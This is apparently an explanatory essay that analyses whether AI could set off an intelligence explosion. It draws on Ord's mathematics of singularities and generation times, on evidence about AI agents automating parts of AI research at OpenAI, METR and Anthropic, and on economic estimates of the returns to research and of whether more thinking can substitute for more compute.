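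The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised by how little it takes to produce a singularity. In one version of his model, people and computers add to the world's knowledge, and computers contribute in proportion to their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it grows as the square of knowledge, because there are more computers and each is faster, knowledge reaches infinity on a finite date. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that bringing the exponent closer to 1 only postpones the date. In the paper's units, knowledge reaches infinity at time 1 with an exponent of 2, at time 10 with an exponent of 1.1 and at time 100 with an exponent of 1.01.

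In this equation, anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord points out that this is because the equation uses a power of A. Suppose instead that A grows at the rate A log A. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. The number of doublings grows exponentially, so A grows far faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity in a finite time. In general, if dA/dt = f(A) and f stays positive, the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards, and there is a singularity only if that integral is finite.

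Ord can imagine how a growth rate of A log A might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, each might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of the total because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. But the range of such cases is narrow. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again, and if ideas get even a little harder to find, growth could slow to exponential or less. If improvement were continuous, faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote would be little more than a curiosity.

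### What changes when improvement comes in rounds

The equation implies that every gain, however small, immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system, test the system and deploy it. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term borrowed from population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its own square. It reaches infinity after one unit of time. If ability instead grows in rounds that each take one unit of time and add the square of current ability at the end, it has only reached 2 by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but ability is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount. Larger gains wouldn't change this, as long as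 each one is finite.

The only way left to reach infinity is for the rounds to get shorter. Ord makes this exact with a theorem. Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the amount by which ability rises in that round. Then:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n = +∞

For ability to pass every finite level before a certain date, the generation times must add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite. If the gains have a finite total, ability can never rise by more than that total. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

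Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after Zeno's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps, and the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition. Doing extremely well on one can't make up for failing the other. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2^A, so that an ability of 10 becomes 10,240 in one round and a number with more than 3,000 digits in the next. This doesn't produce a singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. But a singularity does occur if round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, even if it adds only 1/n to ability.

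However, progress toward that singularity would be slow for most of its course. The generation times add up to about 101 years, and a year before the end, the total gain is still only about 460 times the gain from the first round. In the case without a singularity, ability passes that level within a few rounds. So knowing whether a curve has an asymptote is very little help in predicting how fast things would change in any particular year.

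The result doesn't depend on AI companies working in distinct rounds, which they may not do, since their staff go on improving software while a model trains. Ord also considers smooth growth in which today's rate of improvement depends on what AI could do some fixed time ago. Growth can again be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity unless the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

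### Solomonoff's series with a three-month minimum

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff built one of the earliest models of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that buying intelligent machines enlarges that community. At the time, the cost was halving every four years. Once the machines matched the human community in number and ability, the cost would halve every two years, which would make more machines affordable and shorten the next halving. His equations reached infinity after about four and a half to 21 and a half years, depending on how much people spent. He said that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid.

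Ord simplifies this to the series that Chalmers took from Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in half a year, and so on. In the theorem's terms, the generation times add up to four years and the gains have no limit.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, which is about how long a large training run takes today. The first four rounds still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round also takes three months.

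| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum (start = 1) | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | | 512 |
| 6 years | | 8,192 |
| 10 years | | about 540 million |

With the minimum, speed no longer has an asymptote. From the fourth round onwards it doubles four times a year, which is ordinary exponential growth at 16-fold annually. But the minimum makes much less practical difference than the gap between 32 and infinity suggests. It delays a thousandfold rise in speed from just before the four-year mark to five years and three months.

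The length of the shortest possible round matters more than whether a minimum exists. With a minimum of one day, Solomonoff's series would still have no asymptote, but speed would double 30 times in the month after the four-year mark, a billionfold increase.

The doubling time can keep falling, as the continuous equation predicts, without a singularity, because it depends on both how long a round lasts and how much it achieves. Suppose a company's rounds always take a year. The first brings one doubling of ability, the next two, then four, then eight. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, halving at each step as in Solomonoff's series. After four years, ability has doubled 15 times and is about 33,000 times its starting level. It will keep growing faster than exponentially, but it will never reach infinity because each better system can't start work until the year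 is up.

Rising growth rates can mislead people in the same way. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold without approaching an asymptote. Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on what happens later. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

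### Whether AI could keep shortening the rounds

One reply is that training runs don't have to take three months. In a study of automated AI research for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI researchers could use some of their discoveries to make training faster. If a run takes two months and the researchers make training 30 times as efficient, they could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. Companies also have some choice over how long to train, and would have good reason to prefer shorter runs if a model was likely to be out of date by the time it was ready.

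Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, provided each run can be "somewhat faster than the last". That condition is too weak to guarantee a mathematical singularity. Runs of 3 months, 1.5 months, 1 month, 0.75 months and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If each run were instead 10 per cent shorter than the one before, infinitely many would fit into 30 months. Ord credits Moravec with finding roughly how fast successive generations of machines must become to produce a singularity. There is none if the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, but there is one if it is n² times as fast.

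Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay from retraining. Its central guess is that, ignoring training, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Including training raises this to six, because researchers have to use one doubling to halve the length of training runs. That would slow the acceleration by only about 20 per cent. The note also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. In that model, software efficiency becomes infinite after about 16 months, compared with 5 months without retraining.

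These figures can't rule out a minimum delay, because the calculations don't include one. The 20 per cent figure assumes that companies can always shorten training by spreading the work over more chips. If they can't, the delay could be much longer, according to the note. The model with the sudden start lets a system benefit from better algorithms continuously as it retrains, so there is no fixed wait between a discovery and its use.

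Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades, and better pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the improvements would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors do seem to level off. Eth and Davidson don't claim that training could keep getting shorter forever either. Generation times therefore almost certainly have some minimum, but nobody has measured it, and it could be well below the length of today's training runs.

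### Infinity on one scale and not on another

It is also unclear what A should measure. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another. The same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Whether AI progress as a whole is exponential, or faster, also depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale.

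A mathematical singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, so Ord's test has the same result on either scale. This partly answers Chalmers's worry that an argument for an intelligence explosion may work on one scale and fail on another.

It doesn't answer the worry completely, because on some scales a modest achievement counts as infinite. A system that gets 99 per cent of a certain kind of task right fails about once in every 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails about once in every 1,000. At 100 per cent, the average number of tasks between failures would be infinite, but the system would only have stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. An early description had an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which light can't escape,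 and it took them decades to establish that the infinity came only from their choice of coordinates.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is somewhat like the average time between failures. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, however long the task. It might still lack originality or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Even with unlimited computing efficiency, AI might still be worse than people at work that nobody knows how to score. A mathematical singularity in one of these measures could therefore occur without a singularity in the futurist sense.

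### How much could happen without an asymptote

Ray Kurzweil, a futurist closely associated with the idea of the singularity, doesn't expect anything to become infinite. According to Ord, he preferred the A log A form partly because it avoids an asymptote, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil writes in "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that growth rates will stay finite but become so extreme that they seem to "rupture the fabric of human history".

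A year later, Kurzweil (2006) defended this position against the writer Kevin Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity isn't a single moment. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, where nothing is infinite but outsiders can hardly see what lies beyond. He also compared it to the early internet. When the internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took much interest. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, the same eightfold rise, and the effects on the world were far greater.

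Ord sketches how an explosion without an asymptote might go if each round improves AI by the same proportion:

1. While people do the research, AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and progress is faster than exponential.
3. Once AI does all of it and the rounds can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
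4. AI approaches some limit and progress levels off.

The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic could be the start of the second stage or a single step up. The final limit could be the best possible intelligence, but Ord lists several limits that might come first, including a lack of training data and the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. So after an intelligence explosion, AI might be far ahead of people in many ways and still be far from perfect.

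Growth can also be very fast when every doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson give an extreme example in their Forethought study, with returns to research of 0.9, just below the level needed for acceleration. If the first doubling of AI capacity takes three days, capacity still doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they equate to five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The second year brings only about a year and a half's worth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a 60 per cent chance that, if progress does accelerate, more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year. Its model limits how efficient software can become, so this estimate doesn't depend on anything reaching infinity.

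Faster progress can be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. Ord's last example is the path of progress people would have followed by themselves, but ten times as fast, so that each year brings a decade of advances. Work on safety and public debate about what to allow might not speed up to match. Each new model could be so far ahead of the last that nobody had time to learn from the problems of the ones in between. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have the equivalent of a lead of several years.

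Solomonoff had a similar concern in 1985. His equations went to infinity, but he thought that "a bit high" and expected the scientific community, including machines, to become at least a hundred times larger. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, rockets, nuclear power, the hydrogen bomb and computers arriving in a single year.

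## Whether AI can do the research that people still do

In Ord's sketch of an explosion, progress becomes faster than exponential while AI takes over more and more of the research. Most people on both sides of the argument accept that AI can now write code. They disagree about whether it can do the rest of the job, especially deciding what to try and knowing whether it worked.

Epoch AI divides the building of a leading model into six kinds of work. OpenAI used this scheme in September 2026 to sort what its own agents do:

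1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design the research ideas and the engineering.
3. Build the code and datasets.
4. Run the training, the tests and the hardware.
5. Analyse the experiments and the models.
6. Communicate the findings and decisions.

Researchers analyse each set of experiments to decide which to run next. Mistakes matter most when they choose which changes to put into the next large training run, because a wrong choice can waste months.

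### What OpenAI's agents manage

The agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. The table gives OpenAI's estimates, published in November 2026, of how often its agents finish a task without human help.

| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (whole category) | 69% |
| Analysis (whole category) | 58% |
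| Research infrastructure (whole category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI gives the figures for monitoring and launching runs and for the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for whole categories, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the other two.

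The agents did better at analysis than at building infrastructure, which is surprising if one thinks of AI as good at code and bad at interpretation. But these success rates cover only the tasks that staff chose to hand over. A researcher might give an agent a routine analysis and keep one that a big decision depends on. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so the rates reflect people's habits as well as the agents' ability.

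The table does not cover decision-making. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. By itself, this is weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because a decision can take one sentence and the code that follows from it thousands of lines. However, OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

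The company thinks it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters a lot. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

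Agents seem to have taken over much of the ordinary troubleshooting of experiments, but they can't find every fault that an expert can. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks. Experienced people have solved these problems, so a lack of taste about what is interesting can't explain all the failures.

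### When the task comes with a score

Most tests of AI as a researcher set a goal that a program can measure. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, or a little over three working days, on METR's new, harder tasks. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. If the pace held, the time horizon would reach a month of skilled work (about 170 hours) in nine or ten months.

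Measurements of such long tasks are less reliable than those of short ones. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. The revision also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed the set of tasks. The 27-hour figure is also for tasks with checkable answers, so it does not show how long a task a model could complete if nobody had defined success beforehand.

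PostTrainBench is closer to what an AI company does. The agent gets small language models and a fixed amount of time to improve them by further training, and a program then scores the models on question-answering tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite a note on the benchmark's leaderboard that a person had to tell GPT-5.5 to carry on each time it stopped before its time was up. They also mention OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with this stage of training for a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though this isn't in the 81-page document on the new models' capabilities and risks. As with Flint, it's unclear from the word "helped" which parts people did.

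Anthropic's study of weak models supervising strong ones is the clearest case of agents outperforming people. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's score and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while the agents closed 97 per cent. If those scores were 60 and 80 per cent, a strong model learning from the weak one would score 64.6 per cent with the researchers' result and 79.4 per cent with the agents'.

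The agents had 800 hours, about ten times what the people had together if each person worked 40 hours in the week. But the agents' work cost only about $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra time. The score that people had devised was more important than the extra time, because the agents could use it after each experiment to check whether they were getting closer. But the score didn't show that their method wouldn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which anyone deciding whether to use the method in a large training run would have needed to know beforehand.

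A score doesn't guarantee that agents will do well, either. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR estimates that a 1 per cent gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, much of it on ideas that fail. The models started from an already very fast version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent, Opus 4.8 about 1.5, and two older models nothing. At METR's estimated rate, which it calls very uncertain, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent.

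That is much less impressive than the 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's similar test, where the model started with code that still had plenty of inefficiency to remove. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company Prime Intellect reported that agents beat its human baseline on the same problem through a large automated search.

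### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents do when nobody can reduce the goal to a number. Earlier attempts to find out had submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewing is so erratic that one acceptance proves little. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. Kirgis and colleagues instead found researchers who had written papers for NeurIPS 2026 and not yet made them public. The experiment went like this:

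1. The authors of each paper wrote down one of its central questions without hinting at a promising approach. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables faces data unlike the data it learned from.
2. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. It had $3,000 of model use, rented chips, the open web and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.
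3. The agent wrote a paper, and authors of the original paper graded it as they would a conference submission.

The papers scored 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators had put the chance of at least a weak acceptance at a median of 30 per cent.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only over logistics, the deadline and the readability of the final papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

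The problems began when the agents had to test those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial examples. It had more than a hundred hours left and spent them on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

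Both agents had a second copy of the model review their drafts. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The reviewing copy listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them about equally. The reviewing copy may not have been a good judge, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

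The same weakness appeared when Kirgis and colleagues used AI to improve the agents. After some pilot runs, they asked Claude Fable 5 to rewrite the software around the agent to prevent the failures they had seen. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the main problems. This small attempt at self-improvement went wrong because the model generalized from so little evidence. But Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so an unrestricted model might have done better.

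Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Some of the core researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, although that agent found a real dataset and spent its whole budget, in just over two days. The original researchers had months, but the agents that settled on an approach in the first few hours and left money unspent don't seem to have been short of time.

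The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that leading agents in mid-2026 couldn't produce useful answers to open questions. It is weaker evidence about the newest models. Because people supplied the questions, it doesn't test whether an agent can find questions worth asking.

METR's November report covers some newer models on work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to grade. The researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at designing tests too. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

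### Why checkable tasks can mislead

Anthropic's agents and those of Kirgis and colleagues both worked on long AI research projects, but one set of agents beat people by a wide margin and the other failed. The studies also differed in budget, models and number of agents, so the score can't explain the whole difference in results, but there are good reasons to think it helped a lot.

An agent that gets a score after every experiment can skip part of a researcher's job. It doesn't have to know which results matter, because it can try hundreds of things and keep whatever raises the score. Without a score, it has to decide whether a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong, the test was too small or the code has a bug. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment made these decisions badly.

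Some evidence also supports the earlier worry that reinforcement learning improves benchmark skills fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on a fourth, WeirdML V2, whose format had not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, though there was too little earlier data to be sure.

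Even in programming, work can pass automatic tests and still not be good enough. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and would have refused to merge roughly half. An agent's benchmark score could therefore be about double the share of its work that maintainers would accept, at least without further feedback. The study's agents date from before March 2026, and newer ones probably write better code.

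### The reply that AI research is itself checkable

All of this matters less because much of AI research consists of tasks whose results can be checked. Researchers can measure whether a model predicts text better, trains faster or uses less memory. Chan and colleagues argue that agents can quickly test changes to AI systems, observe the results and find out which changes speed up their own progress. A biologist, by contrast, may have to wait months for results from cells or patients.

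Kirgis and colleagues allow that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress, and they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving results on well-defined measurements. Their experiment also suggests a way to train judgement. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, a company could use its ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning, though nobody has shown that current AI reviewers are that reliable.

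The reply is weaker for the largest decisions. Testing a change on a full-sized model is slow and expensive, so researchers test it on a small one and try to predict its effect at full size. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how well this works. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but people can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and more research might improve the method. For now, somebody has to judge which small results to trust when choosing what goes into the next training run. If the predictions became good enough, that choice would become a checkable task as well.

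### The arithmetic of leftover tasks

How much this judgement matters depends on how much of the work it takes up. Suppose AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With Anthropic's 26 per cent and AI that works instantly, this gives the earlier figure of 1.35. The table shows how the result changes as AI takes over more of the work.

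| AI's share of the work | AI's speed at it (people = 1) | Speed of the whole job | Share of the time that people's part now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | instant | 1.35 | 100% |
| 90% | 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 95% | 100 | 17 | 84% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Once AI does 90 per cent of the work at 100 times human speed, making it ten times faster adds only about 8 per cent to the overall speed, while handing it half of the work people still do adds more than 80 per cent. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

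A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff allows a rough calculation in the other direction. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of the people on their team. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive, which is the same as removing 40 per cent of the work. This figure is weak evidence because it rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but it is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

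The formula leaves out the time people spend checking what AI has done. If AI does 90 per cent of the work at 100 times human speed, the speed-up is about 9 times. It falls to about 5 times if checking that work takes people a tenth as long as doing it used to. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

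The formula also errs in the opposite direction, because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same. When experiments become cheap, a company can run more of them and rely less on choosing well. If a good researcher's ideas work one time in five, five tries give a 67 per cent chance of at least one success. A system whose ideas work one time in ten needs 10 or 11 tries for about the same chance. Running roughly twice as many experiments hardly matters if each takes five minutes, but it matters enormously if each is a three-month training run. The system must also recognise a success, and use its budget on enough tries, which the Opus 4.8 agents didn't do.

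### What limits the whole process now

The main limit at present is probably judging results, which includes noticing that finished code is wrong, working out what a failed experiment means, and deciding whether a finding should be used in the next training run. Agents can usually suggest plausible ideas and set up the experiments, and they can sometimes beat people when someone supplies a trustworthy score. They do much worse when they have to set the standard themselves. OpenAI's staff still consider themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

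The limit could also be engineering more than scientific taste. Agents succeed 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, which leaves people with a lot to do. This obstacle might disappear fairly soon if agents mainly lack experience of the companies' huge internal systems. But if they fail because they can't tell when a complicated change is wrong, they have the same problem of judgement at a smaller scale. The published success rates don't show which explanation is right.

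Outsiders would need to know how researchers at a leading company now divide their time among the stages, and how long each stage delays the next model, to settle the matter. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how tightly they would constrain progress. The limit could also move quickly. An OpenAI pretraining researcher still felt better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last long. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's report, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so an improvement in AI's judgement could be well under way before anyone measured it.

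## Whether gains come faster than they get harder

If AI took over all of AI research, including the judgement that people still supply, progress would probably jump at first because the new workforce would be so large. It would keep accelerating only if each improvement in software added research capacity faster than the next improvement got harder to find. Most estimates from past data suggest that it would. But companies made that progress while their computing power was multiplying every year, and a standard correction for holding computing power fixed is enough to reverse the result.

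### Estimating r from past research

To estimate the returns to research, r, one roughly divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and output by existing estimates of the average rate of software progress. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest, but the uncertainty is large. Of the 90 per cent ranges that Chan and colleagues give, only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

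Paper counts are a crude measure of research. The Transformer, for instance, relies on a technique that came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. The output data are also thin, with one average growth rate per field instead of a year-by-year record.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget, r is about 0.96, compared with 1.9 for the same technology when research effort is measured by counting papers. The 0.96 estimate is probably too low, since OpenAI also draws on academic research, which has grown more slowly.

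Neither measure accounts for the difference between having more researchers and having better ones. Chan and colleagues note that the true r could be higher as a result. Ho and Whitfill add that AI's intelligence may have grown much more slowly than its efficiency, which would lower r if the aim is to explain intelligence.

### From r to a tenfold speed-up

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues work out what these estimates would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They average the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 for the effect of research effort and β = 1.01 for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r is about 1.39. Then:

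1. The pace of progress is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39, where A is software efficiency.
2. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
3. For the pace to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5.
4. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so they use that for the first doubling.
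5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17.

After about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from the larger workforce. In other respects it is quite generous. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If we keep r at 1.39 and set λ to 1, so that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

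The result is much more sensitive to r. The table varies r by changing β, while keeping λ at 1.40 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 63% | 12 months | 63 |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 |
| 1.2 | 85% | 23 months | 4.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 3 years 4 months | 1 |
| 0.73 | 143% | about 21 years | 0.04 |

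All these values lie within the ranges that Chan and colleagues report, so those ranges allow anything from a sixtyfold speed-up within a year to progress that slows almost to a halt.

The table also holds r constant. If r stayed at 1.39, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold point, so r has to fall at some stage. Chan and colleagues say that physical and computational limits must eventually bring it below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

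If β rises by 0.05 with each doubling, r falls gradually from 1.39 to about 1 after eight doublings and keeps falling. The pace of progress then peaks at about 3.3 times today's after 19 months and returns to roughly today's after 17 doublings. Those doublings take a little over three years instead of more than six, so people would still see about twice as much progress over that period as they otherwise would have. Progress would then continue to slow.

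r could also stay high for longer than that. Davidson and Houlden assume that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. That would leave room for 20 to 53 doublings. These are assumptions, however, and they concern how far away the limits are more than how quickly progress would slow on the way there.

### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

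Researchers improve AI by running experiments as well as by thinking. A software improvement that lets a company run twice as many AI researchers doesn't give it twice as many chips for their experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they can do so only up to a point, after which the shortage limits how fast research can progress.

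Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. They did this in two ways:

- In the first version, research combines staff with raw computing power. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more that its share of their spending rose. That is how firms behave when one input can replace another. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.
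- In the second version, research combines staff with experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Because those runs grew so quickly, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the result can't be told apart from zero, at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

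The two versions use the same prices and companies. They give opposite answers because one measures an experiment by the computing it uses and the other by its size relative to the largest training run.

Neither estimate is very secure. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The first depends on how one prices computing power, and an alternative method lowers it to 0.89, slightly below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing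 in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the result would change little, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the result could change considerably.
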